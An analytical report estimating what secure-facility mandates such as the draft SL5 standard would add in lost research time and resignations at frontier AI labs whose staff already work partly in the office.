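# What secure-site rules would cost AI labs that already work in person

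## The question: what a secure site would add to present practice

A secure-site mandate requires certain work to be done inside a protected facility. A government can impose one, or a company can adopt its own. In AI, such proposals concern the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The proposals are meant to stop foreign states from stealing the labs' models and research. The strict versions would move some researchers into guarded, shielded rooms, ban phones there, end the researchers' access from home and admit nobody without a thorough background check.

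The frontier labs already expect staff in the office for much of the week, mostly in San Francisco. A decision about a secure-site rule should therefore depend on the cost it would add to this practice. The rule looks very expensive when compared with letting staff work from wherever they like, but the added cost for these labs might be anything from a small part of the whole cost of secure work to most of it.

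### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights as huge amounts of data run through the model. The finished weights are stored in a file, so anyone who copies that file has the model.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains why stealing a model's weights is much cheaper than building an equivalent model. A rival who builds one needs the computing power, the training data and the research behind it. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious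 actors could also remove a stolen model's safeguards, and they would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain its developer.

It is unclear whether states have already done this. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) says lab insiders reported that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. Both could be true, since a competent theft leaves no public record, but the insiders are anonymous and outsiders cannot check their account. The case for a mandate is based more on what states would attempt than on any documented loss.

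The second asset is research secrets, meaning the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so a rival who learns a year's worth of techniques gains about as much as by tripling its stock of chips. Stolen weights give a thief one working model straight away, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

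Weights and techniques leak in different ways, which affects how many people a mandate has to cover. Weights run to terabytes and can stay on a few servers, so a lab can control what leaves them and let staff use the model through interfaces that make copying hard. A technique may fit into a few sentences, so it can leak through an overheard phone call, a chat at a party or a screen seen through a window. Protecting it means restricting the people who know it, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a sharper conflict with productivity for techniques than for weights.

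In *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner roughly guessed that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens at a given lab needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough. The covered staff, meaning the employees whose work falls under the mandate, could therefore be a small group or most of a research department. The choice of whom to cover affects the total cost more than any other choice in the design of a mandate.

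### Why the work has to happen in one place

Most proposals borrow two ideas from government security. One is the SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), or sensitive compartmented information facility, a room or building that the US government has accredited for highly classified material. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), a SCIF is meant to keep unauthorised people from seeing or hearing the material, detect break-ins, and protect against stray signals from electronic equipment, which an eavesdropper can use to reconstruct information. The specifications cover walls, doors, windows, soundproofing and alarms, and restrict phones and other portable devices that can record.

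A secure site limits how fast information can get out, but people inside can still read and talk freely. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a proposal to use SCIFs for outside audits of AI models, describes the access as "human-bandwidth", meaning a screen and a keyboard with no USB port or printer. Someone could still memorise a good idea, though not terabytes of weights, so the strict proposals also require vetting.

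The other device is the air gap, the absence of any connection between a network and outside networks, which in practice means someone carries data across on a disk. CISA's *Glossary Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines it as an arrangement in which two systems have no physical connection and data moves between them only by hand, under human control.

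An air-gapped network and a shielded, alarmed workspace together leave little scope for working from home. A laptop at home cannot reach an air-gapped network, and a link that let it do so would mean the network was no longer air-gapped. Taking the files home on a disk would put them in a room with thin walls and no shielding or alarm. At the highest of their five security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out all remote work on protected techniques and raise the possibility that staff live on site.

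Neither device settles where the site must be. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to protect against the most capable states, allows offices "such as in San Francisco" on the isolated network if they meet the same physical rules. A mandate could therefore require a shielded office in San Francisco (the city version), a secure site within driving distance (the regional version) or a site beside a distant data centre (the remote version). Their costs could differ enormously even if their physical protection were similar.

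### Marginal cost

The marginal cost of a mandate is the cost it adds to the baseline, which is how a lab's staff work today. Suppose a rule requires five days a week on site, and one employee already attends five days while another attends three. Under the rule, both make five trips a week, so their total attendance cost is the same. The marginal attendance cost is zero for the first employee and the loss of two days a week at home for the second.

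Besides attendance, the baseline includes where the office is, which devices people use, whether they can log in at night and what vetting they have gone through. Someone who works in the office five days a week may also check a training run from home at eleven in the evening, and a secure-site mandate would end that.

Estimates of what a secure site would add also go out of date as working practices change. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) described a culture in which working from a Starbucks was not unusual, and reported that some people ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. A secure site would have taken away a good deal of freedom then, but stricter attendance rules may have removed that freedom since.

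### Two intuitions

One view is that secure-site rules would take little more from staff who already live near the office and commute, since they have mostly lost the benefits of working at home. Some of the security is probably in place as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already follow the measures at their two lowest security levels. Private firms can also protect secrets without operating like military bases. Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms, which keep theirs even though an hour's conversation could give a competitor the whole advantage. On this view, a secure site in a city would need only better walls, a locker for phones and some paperwork.

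The opposing view is that other restrictions would matter more than attendance. Researchers at these labs chose a particular city, work with their own phones and open internet access, and have colleagues from all over the world. Already working in the office five days a week would not make up for losing any of these. Harris and Harris argue that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast is incompatible with the security that the most advanced AI would need. They also report that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals. A rule that admits people by nationality would exclude some of them regardless of their attendance. Even at its second-highest security level, the RAND framework keeps personal devices out of secure areas, bars AI coding assistants that run on outside companies' servers, and requires approval for foreign travel.

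These two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different burdens. The first is right about days worked from home, and probably about commuting too if the site stays in the city. The second is right that already working in person doesn't reduce the other burdens, but it doesn't include an estimate of their size. Leaving out a phone ban that takes ten minutes a day would barely change the first view's total, but leaving out vetting that removes a fifth of a research team would make that total badly wrong.

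Expert opinion does not settle the matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists and found them split over security measures that would hurt productivity. Most on both sides accepted that security was needed and that the loss of productivity would be large, but they disagreed on whether the need justified the loss. They were also judging secure work as a whole, without separating out the effects of what labs already do. The list of participants shows only one with expertise in AI research, though AI researchers could best say how a day without a phone or an evening login affects an experiment.

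### The accounting

The extra cost of a mandate breaks down as follows:

```
extra cost = covered staff × (home days lost + added travel
                              + device and after-hours losses)
           + waiting and exclusion under vetting
           + departures × time to replace
```

The unit is the researcher-day, one working day of one researcher. Each term needs some care if the sum is to count everything once.

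- Home days lost are days that a person now works at home and would have to work on site. The research on such a day still gets done. The day enters the sum only at what the switch costs: the trip to the present office, plus or minus any difference in how much the person achieves there. For people who work better among colleagues the term could even be negative.
- Added travel is the extra distance when the secure site lies beyond the present office. It falls on every working day, including those of people who already attend all week.
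- Device and after-hours losses cover time that people lose for want of a phone, the open internet or outside software, and evening or weekend work that stops because nobody can log in from home.
- Waiting and exclusion cover people who cannot start until their vetting ends, less whatever unprotected work they can do meanwhile, and people whom the rule shuts out for good. An excluded person costs the lab their working days until a replacement is up to speed.
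- Departures are resignations that the mandate causes, beyond those that would have happened anyway. A person whom the rule has already excluded does not count here again.

A hypothetical example compares the effects of attendance and distance. A researcher who works 46 weeks a year and now attends three days a week would move 92 home days to the office. If commuting takes an hour out of each eight-hour day, that researcher loses 11.5 working days a year, while a colleague who already attends five days loses none. If the site is also half an hour farther away in each direction, both lose another hour on each of 230 days, or almost 29 working days each per year. These are upper limits, since some travel time comes out of sleep and leisure rather than research. Even so, a fairly modest increase in distance takes more time than the move to full attendance, and researchers who already attend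 every day lose just as much time to it.

Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should accept security measures even if they slowed every lab by 10%, because keeping a lead while working at 90% speed is better than losing all of it to theft. He used the 10% as an illustration, not a measured estimate. If progress were proportional to researchers' time, a 10% slowdown would equal 23 lost days per researcher in a 230-day working year. It may well not be, because so much depends on computing power.

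Recurring and one-off costs need separate totals. Travel, lost days working from home and limits on devices recur every year. The first round of vetting and the resignations that follow an announcement mostly happen once, although each new hire will also have to wait for vetting. A mandate could look ruinous in its first year and tolerable in its fifth, and a combined figure would hide that difference.

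This report also keeps money separate from research time at first. The formula leaves out construction, guards and retention bonuses because a lab can pay for them without losing a day of research. Converting researcher-days into dollars requires a price per day, and the result depends heavily on whether that price is the researcher's pay or the value to the lab of getting results sooner.

No lab has published a direct measurement of any of this, so each part of the estimate has to come from the nearest real case. None of those cases is a frontier lab moving into a SCIF. Evidence on a distant site comes from the relocation of two US research agencies to Kansas City, and evidence on longer commutes from inventors whose employers moved. OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence have tried limits on devices. A June 2026 order on foreign nationals at Anthropic is relevant to vetting, and Los Alamos National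 Laboratory has long operated under all the burdens at once. Days worked from home are the exception, because the labs' own attendance rules provide most of the information needed for that part of the estimate.

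## How much the labs already work in person: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others

A lab's "in-person culture" can mean the attendance its rules require, the days staff actually come in, or just very long hours. A secure-site mandate would affect each of these differently. The written rules are mostly public and easy to compare. There is much less evidence on actual attendance and hours, and accounts of very long weeks rarely include where people worked.

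### Written rules

OpenAI asks its research staff in San Francisco to work in the office three days a week. Two job postings state this in the same words and offer help with relocation: *Research Program Manager*, online in late November 2026, and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an August posting for the team that shapes ChatGPT's character. A third, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, online in June, also has the three-day rule but is open to exceptional remote candidates who can work independently. OpenAI allows this exception even though a mandate might well cover the job, which involves training and testing models.

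Anthropic's rule is much looser. All staff must spend at least 25% of their time in an office, and some roles may require more, according to an August job posting, *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026). That comes to a day and a quarter each week or one full week in four, and both patterns seem to exist. According to Anthropic's careers page in November 2026, *Shape how AI meets the world*, most staff are in the Bay Area and come to the office regularly, while some live farther away and come in for one week a month. The company also offers home office stipends and commuter benefits. The claim that leading labs expect people in the office for much of the week is therefore not true of Anthropic's written minimum, though it may well describe what most of its staff do.

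Google DeepMind is part of Google, which normally lets employees work from home two days a week (Paoli, 2025, *Google is tightening its 'Work from Anywhere' policy*). They can also work from somewhere other than home or the office for up to four weeks a year, but since the summer of 2025 even a single day away has counted as a full week. DeepMind may be less strict than the rest of the company. In 2025 Google told many remote employees who lived within 50 miles of an office to come in three days a week, but the trade site HRKatha reported that DeepMind was among the exceptions.

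Microsoft AI, the division under Mustafa Suleyman, is stricter. Drawing on reporting by Business Insider, Shibu (2025) writes in *Microsoft’s AI CEO Has a Strict In-Person Work Policy* that staff who live near an office must be there at least four days a week, and that an executive directly under Suleyman must approve any exception. Meta has required three days a week since September 2023, except from people it hired as remote workers. It is unclear whether its superintelligence group follows a stricter rule.

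It is also unclear what xAI and Safe Superintelligence now require. Fortune reporter Nolan says staff at X, the social network that Elon Musk also controls, must come in five days a week. That is the closest evidence for xAI, but applying the same rule to its researchers would be a guess.

The third column below shows the most days a year each rule allows someone to work from home, assuming 46 working weeks. A five-day office mandate would take away at most that many days at home from a person who lives near the office.

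| Lab | Written minimum | Home days a year at the minimum | Main sites | Exceptions | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 days a week | 92 | San Francisco | Exceptional remote candidates on at least one research team | OpenAI, June to November 2026 |
| Anthropic | 25% of working time, more in some roles | 173 | San Francisco Bay Area | Some staff come in one week a month | Anthropic, August and November 2026 |
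| Google DeepMind | 3 days a week (Google's general rule) | 92 | London; Mountain View, California | Up to four weeks a year from elsewhere | Paoli, October 2025 |
| Microsoft AI | 4 days a week for staff near an office | 46 | Silicon Valley | Only with an executive's approval | Shibu, November 2025 |
| Meta | 3 days a week (company-wide) | 92 | Menlo Park, California | People hired as remote workers | Paoli, October 2025 |

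Not everyone at Anthropic could add 173 office days a year. A person who lives in San Francisco and comes in about one day a week could in principle do it, but someone who flies in for one week a month would have to move or resign under a five-day mandate. OpenAI's remote researchers would face the same choice. Neither company says how many such people it has. A lab could keep them by leaving them out of the covered staff, but then they could not work on anything protected.

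### San Francisco, Silicon Valley and London

A shielded office can spare people a longer commute only if it is near the office they use now. It is reasonably accurate to say that OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly in San Francisco, but this is not true of the other labs.

Even Anthropic's research is spread across more than one city. In April 2026, *Join our team*, the company's list of open jobs, included a research engineering job based only in San Francisco. But an engineer writing low-level code for AI chips could choose San Francisco, New York or Seattle, and a senior scientist working on reward models, which score a model's answers during training, could work remotely with some travel. A single secure site in San Francisco would be far from anyone who had chosen New York or Seattle, or who worked remotely from elsewhere.

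Job postings are a poor measure of where researchers work, even though they are public and state a city. Denain and Hutcheson of the research group Epoch AI examined the leading labs' open roles in March 2026 for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026). Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Only a little over half of the sales jobs were in the United States. A count of all postings by city would therefore understate San Francisco's share of research, perhaps by a lot. Denain and Hutcheson also point out that one posting may lead to ten hires or to none, and that a team with 20 open roles may not exist yet. Anthropic's statement that most of its staff are in the Bay Area avoids these problems, but it covers the whole company, and the Bay Area extends far beyond San Francisco.

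Most of Suleyman's team at Microsoft works in Silicon Valley rather than at the company's headquarters near Seattle. Google has been concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View, more than 30 miles from San Francisco. A shielded office in San Francisco would be the city version of a mandate for most OpenAI staff, but the regional version for someone who lives near Mountain View, with a long drive each way. All of these labs would get the city version only if the government accepted several sites or each lab converted its own building.

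If a mandate accepted only American sites, Google DeepMind staff in London whose work it covered would have to emigrate, however many days they now spend in the office. About 1,200 DeepMind employees there are due to vote on whether to form a union, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Not all of them do research that a mandate would cover, but London houses much of Google's AI research and development. Google doesn't seem to be preparing to leave. In November 2026 it announced a plan to buy 6 Pancras Square in King's Cross, where it has been since 2016, according to the company blog post *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* (Alessi, 2026).

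A lab could instead let covered staff stay in two countries, with a secure site in each. Google's experience suggests that this has drawbacks too. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the split between London and Mountain View complicated decisions and frustrated researchers on both sides. During 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google's AI research, and Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding effort, moved to California, while some other senior people in London left. Employees also told Fortune (2026) that the summer's reorganisation was moving power back to Mountain View. These departures can't be used to estimate the losses from a forced move, because Google was months late with its best model at the time, rivals were offering a share in forthcoming stock market listings, and at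 least one of those who left London did so to start a company that raised $1.1 billion.

### Actual attendance and very long weeks

Actual attendance may be well above the written minimum. In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sent a memo advising staff to come to the office at least five times a week and describing 60 hours of work as the "sweet spot" for productivity, according to Fortune (2026). The memo did not change Google's rule, which still allowed two home days a week in October 2025. But Brin is closely involved with Gemini, Google's main AI model, and an ambitious person on that project may have treated his advice as the real requirement. If so, that person would lose no home days under a five-day mandate, rather than the 92 implied by the written rule.

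In a 2025 posting for a job managing its offices, Anthropic described a strong in-person presence and asked for five days a week on site. This is a similar but weaker hint, because someone who oversees the catering has to be there every day and a researcher may not. Badge records would show how often staff at every lab come in. Without them, the home days in the table are best treated as maximums for staff who live near the office.

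The best-known accounts of long hours come from an August 2026 BBC report based on interviews with current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) summarises it. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during development pushes that lasted for weeks. A former technical employee of OpenAI worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, and now works 50 to 60 at another AI startup outside its busiest periods. Meta staff described late nights, weekend work and a feeling of always being on call.

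These figures are hard to generalise from. Most of the people were anonymous, some had already left, and those who are unhappy with their hours have more reason to talk to a journalist. A 90-hour week is nearly 13 hours a day with no day off, which people can keep up for a product launch but surely not for a year. The 70-hour figure comes from one person. Still, Brin's 60 hours and the interviews both suggest long hours, and researchers at these labs probably work more than 40 hours in a typical week.

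How much a secure site would reduce working hours depends on where people work their extra hours. Someone who works 70 hours a week and spends ten hours in the office on each of five days has 20 hours left for evenings and weekends. A ban on remote access puts all 20 at risk, more than a quarter of the week's work, if they are worked at home, but none if they are worked at an office that stays open day and night. The former OpenAI employee went in on Saturdays or Sundays to catch up and to check that nothing had broken, so at least some of this work already happens on site. People on call, however, usually need to be able to respond from wherever they are. If something broke at night, someone without a login at home would have to drive in or leave the problem until the next day.

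Long hours therefore do not show that a lab would lose little under a mandate. A lab where people work 70 hours a week, 20 of them from home, would lose more from a ban on remote access than one where everyone leaves at six and does no work at home.

### The work-from-home instruction of August 2026

Anthropic told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay home on Monday 24 and Tuesday 25 August 2026, after its security contractor, Allied Universal, warned that the guards might walk out. The two days briefly showed how much of the company's work could go on without the office. The story came from Business Insider, and *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* (Maxwell, 2026) added local background on the labour dispute. TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* also described the instruction as a precaution.

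The guards' union, the Service Employees International Union, denied authorising or threatening a strike for that week. It had been negotiating with Allied and other security firms since April. On 2 September, about a week after the instruction, guards and their supporters gathered in downtown San Francisco to announce that a strike had now been authorised, according to Stand for Security's *Union security officers rally in downtown San Francisco* (2026).

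Anthropic evidently preferred two days of work from home to offices without enough guards. That makes sense only if many employees could work usefully from home at short notice, which fits with the company's 25% rule and home office stipends. Remote access is therefore part of Anthropic's baseline, even for people who normally come in.

It is much less clear what that access included. The instruction went to the San Francisco offices in general, where researchers work alongside lawyers, recruiters and sales staff. A researcher at home may have been able to write code and start experiments, or only read documents and join calls. There is no public account of how much research got done on those two days, or whether anyone could reach model weights from outside the offices.

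Under a secure-site mandate, the same warning would have had a different result, because covered staff could not have taken protected work home and a building that holds a lab's most valuable secrets can hardly open without guards. With 1,000 covered researchers, a two-day closure would lose up to 2,000 researcher-days, less whatever unprotected work they could do elsewhere. That is under 1% of a working year, so one such closure would be tolerable, but it would be a new kind of loss. Today a burst pipe, a wildfire or a labour dispute with the guards is mostly an inconvenience for an AI lab, because staff can carry on from home. A lab with one secure site could not continue protected work through such a disruption unless it built a second site or kept enough guards to get through a strike.

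### From three days to five: the Trip.com trial

The best evidence on what people who live near the office would lose by giving up their home days comes from Trip.com, a travel company based in Shanghai with about 35,000 employees. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, analysed a six-month randomised trial of 1,612 graduate employees there, about half in technical jobs and the rest in areas such as marketing and finance. From August 2021, employees born on an odd-numbered day of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those born on an even-numbered day had to come in all week. Since a person's birthday is unrelated to talent or ambition, a difference between the groups should come from the schedule or from chance.

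The trial compared three required office days with five, the same two schedules that matter for OpenAI, but it moved people from five days to three, and a mandate would do the reverse.

Performance hardly differed between the two groups. Trip.com reviews its staff every six months on a five-grade scale that affects pay and promotion. In each of the four reviews over the following two years, the groups' average grades were almost the same, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded differences of more than about 0.15 of a grade. The groups also did not differ in the parts of the reviews that covered innovation, leadership and other skills. Bloom and colleagues also compared lines of code submitted per day among the 653 computer engineers, and could rule out a difference of 10% or more in either direction.

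This is good evidence that two home days a week have no large effect, good or bad, on software engineers' work, but it does not exclude effects of the size that matter here. In the previous section's example, the extra commuting took at most 11.5 working days a year, or 5% of the working year. A test designed to rule out a 10% effect could easily miss that. The home group at Trip.com saved even less commuting time. Staff used only 40 to 55% of their home days, or roughly 0.9 days a week, and the median round-trip commute was 90 minutes. They therefore saved about an hour and a half a week, less than 4% of a 43-hour working week. Even if they had spent all of that time working, the extra output might not have been detectable.

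The reasonable estimate for lost output is therefore zero, with 11.5 days per researcher per year as a cautious upper limit. Output could also rise slightly if researchers learn more from being around one another than they gain from quiet days at home, but the trial gives little sign of that either.

Trip.com required only three office days a week, but people came in for about four. Bloom, Han and Liang found in an earlier working paper that managers used their home days less than other staff did. If OpenAI's researchers treat their three-day rule the same way, a mandate would take around 40 home days a year from the typical researcher, rather than the full 92.

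The clearest effect in the trial was on resignations. Over the six months, 7.2% of the employees who had to come in all week left the company, against 4.8% of those with the option of home days. For 1,000 covered staff that would mean 24 extra departures in half a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 47, so the true effect could be tiny or twice as large. It also varied a good deal between groups:

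| Employees | Left, five office days | Left, option of two home days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| Non-managers | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| Managers | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Women | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| Men | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Round-trip commute over 90 minutes | 6.0% | 2.9% |

The differences for men and for managers are small enough to be chance. The difference for long commuters narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it makes sense because they save the most time by staying at home. It also suggests that a longer commute and the loss of home days would make each other worse, and a secure site far from people's homes would impose both on many of them at once.

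Several things could make the effect larger at an AI lab. Trip.com gave employees home days they hadn't had before, whereas a mandate would take away days that lab staff already have and may have planned their lives around. Some Trip.com employees who had to come in all week apparently guessed, correctly, that they would soon get home days too, and may have stayed for that reason. Staff under a permanent mandate couldn't expect that. On the other hand, a researcher with a lot of company shares and a rare chance to work on the most capable models probably won't resign over two days a week. Much also depends on whether the rule covers one lab or all of them. If only OpenAI adopted it, a researcher could get the home days back by moving to Anthropic, but that option would disappear if every frontier lab had to follow it.

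Trip.com estimated that each departure cost it about $20,000 in recruitment and training. That figure is of little use for AI labs, where losing a senior researcher can delay a project and may give a competitor the knowledge that the mandate was meant to protect.

The results are least useful for people who work from home the most. Bloom and colleagues expect them to extend to schedules with two or four office days a week, but are unsure about one day or less. Their expectation therefore doesn't cover staff near Anthropic's minimum, and certainly not those who come in one week a month. The trial also took place at a travel company, where the average day lasted 8.6 hours and a missed insight probably mattered less than it could in AI research. A lab's progress may depend on a few unusually good ideas, and average review grades would not show whether people had fewer of them under a particular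 schedule.

Trip.com's home workers also valued being able to deal with a personal errand during the day and catch up in the evening or at the weekend. Under a secure-site mandate, an employee who left at three to collect a child from school would have to go back to the site to finish the day's protected work.

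## What a mandate would require: the SL5 draft standard of 2026

Whether that parent would have to drive back depends on the wording of the rule. The closest thing to a written rule is the draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of the five levels RAND defined in its 2024 report on securing AI model weights. A lab at this level should withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state, with roughly 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

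A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, wrote the draft with help from security staff at the labs. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though this doesn't mean that they endorse the text. No lab has to follow it. The group wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore deals mainly with things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and vetting. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a conference talk, *Security*, that most labs were still finishing Level 2 and moving towards Level 3.

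NIST, the US government's standards agency, put the draft on the agenda of a July workshop on data centre security, along with a RAND standard for Level 3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2026). A future mandate could borrow from any of the three, and one based on Level 3 would presumably be far less strict.

### A day in a Red Zone

Thiergart and colleagues base their secure rooms on the government specifications for SCIFs. A Red Zone is a space where people may store or process protected information, and any computer that can reach that information over the network must be inside one. The rest of the building can be a Black Zone, which has no network path to protected information and can be used as an ordinary office.

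Under the draft standard, researchers would leave their phones, smartwatches and wireless earphones outside, because no wireless device may enter the room. They would go in through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, where the system would check their identity and sensors would check that nobody had followed them in. The room may have a window only if a safety code requires one, and the window must be shielded and impossible to open. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken shell that muffles speech and blocks radio signals, and every computer must connect by cable.

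The draft also bans cameras, microphones and video calls from Red Zones, so two covered researchers in different cities could discuss protected work only by writing over the protected network or travelling to meet. This would be a nuisance for a company like Google DeepMind, whose staff are split between London and California, even if it had an approved site in each place.

Getting through the doors would probably take little time. If each passage takes a minute, a researcher who arrives, goes out for lunch, comes back and leaves would spend four minutes a day on it. Over a 230-day working year that is about 15 hours, or nearly two working days. Anyone who has to step out several times a day to look something up would lose more.

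Bringing in data and software could take longer than bringing in people. The network has an air gap, so new datasets and outside software first go to a separate staging area. Automated tools there screen them for content designed to corrupt AI models, and a person reviews all or a sample of what the tools flag. A researcher who can now install a software package in seconds would have to wait for these checks. Thiergart and colleagues set no time limit, and they concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A cautious lab might therefore hold back a lot of harmless material.

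### Two people at all times

Only people with the highest vetting tier, SenL-5, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a continuous escort by a SenL-5 holder, and everything they do must be logged.

The two-person rule takes almost no extra time during the day, since a second person is always present in a room of thirty researchers. At two in the morning or on a Sunday, however, someone who wants to check a training run may have nobody to sit with. A lab could hire attendants for those times. Keeping two on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten full-time jobs after allowing for holidays. The lab would pay their wages without losing any researcher-days.

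This assumes that two people anywhere in the zone are enough. If the rule required a second person to watch each screen, researchers would have to work in pairs all day and could lose nearly half their time. The draft applies the rule to the zone as a whole, so the milder reading is more likely.

Escorts are a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 people work in Red Zones, 100 of them hold SenL-5, and one escort can watch ten others. The other 900 would need 90 escorts whenever they were all at work, so nearly every SenL-5 holder would spend the day watching colleagues. The lab could instead hire and vet 90 guards, or vet most of its researchers to the highest tier. Yet the draft describes SenL-5 as a tier for custodians of model weights, which suggests a small group. A later version will probably have to let ordinary researchers in unescorted at a lower tier or allow for a large highest tier.

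### The five vetting tiers

SenL stands for Sensitivity Level. The lab gives every job one of five levels, according to how much access it gives to protected models and to the systems that guard them. Obligations build up from one tier to the next:

| Tier | Checks and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits; new screening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
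| SenL-2 | Similar, with more frequent screening | The same |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Notice of travel, approval by two people for critical operations |
| SenL-5 (custodians of weights) | Interviews, intensive monitoring of their use of restricted systems; new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the job |

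The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. But a company can check the answers only against sources it can lawfully access, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough to catch a state's agent. They ask whether the government would have to help. The government may be willing, since Just Security reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed help with personnel vetting among the kinds of support for AI companies.

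Most of the obligations in the table would take a researcher a few hours a year. The draft doesn't specify how long the checks would take or whether people without US citizenship could pass them, and both might matter far more.

### Weight Enclaves and the wider network

The protected network contains Weight Enclaves for systems that read protected weights directly. These systems train and run the models and support interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Each enclave must be in a single building or site, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another.

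Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave. A researcher who wants to examine a protected model writes a program elsewhere on the network and submits it for testing. If it passes, the lab adds a digital signature, which becomes invalid if anyone alters the program. The AI chips check the signature and run only programs with a valid one.

Results leave the enclave over a link whose hardware limits its speed. The draft doesn't set the limit. If the limit were one megabit a second, the weights of a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days to get out. Written answers and summary statistics would pass easily, since the link could carry some 20,000 words of plain text every second. But interpretability work can produce terabytes of raw data, which a researcher would have to analyse inside the enclave, using more code that had been tested and signed.

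This rule could slow the people it affects more than any other rule in the draft. Exploratory research often means running a few lines of code, looking at the result and changing the code, perhaps twenty times in an afternoon. If each version had to wait an hour for a signature, that afternoon's work would take about three days.

The rules for the wider network are much looser. Thiergart and colleagues want it to support rapid prototyping, so code may run there before it has passed full human review. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves must stay in confined environments with limited privileges. These experiments are the main reason for the looser rules, because Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. The rules also help human researchers. Models below the lab's threshold for protection can also run outside the enclaves, so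 a researcher could develop a method on a weaker model without any signing delay and take only the finished version inside.

The task force has yet to find out how much this arrangement would slow research. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a project listing from the research mentoring programme MATS, includes "benchmarking researcher productivity" alongside work on the air gap. The task force is also building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, where it could measure productivity.

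### San Francisco, an hour's drive away, or the desert

For staff who already work in San Francisco, the draft's most important clause allows offices in the city. Encrypted links connect these offices to the data centre. Traffic on each link passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic.

A home cannot qualify as one of these offices. Even with shielding and interlocking doors, it would need a second authorised person present. The draft therefore rules out protected work at home, but it doesn't require anyone to move to the data centre.

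In the city version, a lab would convert a building or some floors near its office, so staff would keep their commute. The lab's own chief security officer could certify the rooms, which avoids waiting for a government inspector. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance self-certification gives, so a government mandate might well not allow it.

The draft's building rules support the case for the regional version. The draft calls for shielding to be included in the design from the start as far as practicable, and for layers of protection around the Red Zone, which may include fences and controlled areas. It leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that different Red Zones share. A lab that rents floors in a downtown tower might find it simpler to build from scratch on cheaper land an hour away. The lab would save on construction, but its staff would spend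 more time travelling.

Both versions would keep the site in California. The draft names California and Illinois as states whose laws might prevent some of the monitoring it requires. A site in Nevada might avoid this problem, but Reno is more than three hours' drive from San Francisco.

The remote version would be the hardest to staff. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that getting all the frontier engineers to move to the desert would be "extremely hard to pull off", which probably explains the San Francisco clause. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicting that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Neither Thiergart nor Ball gave a numerical estimate.

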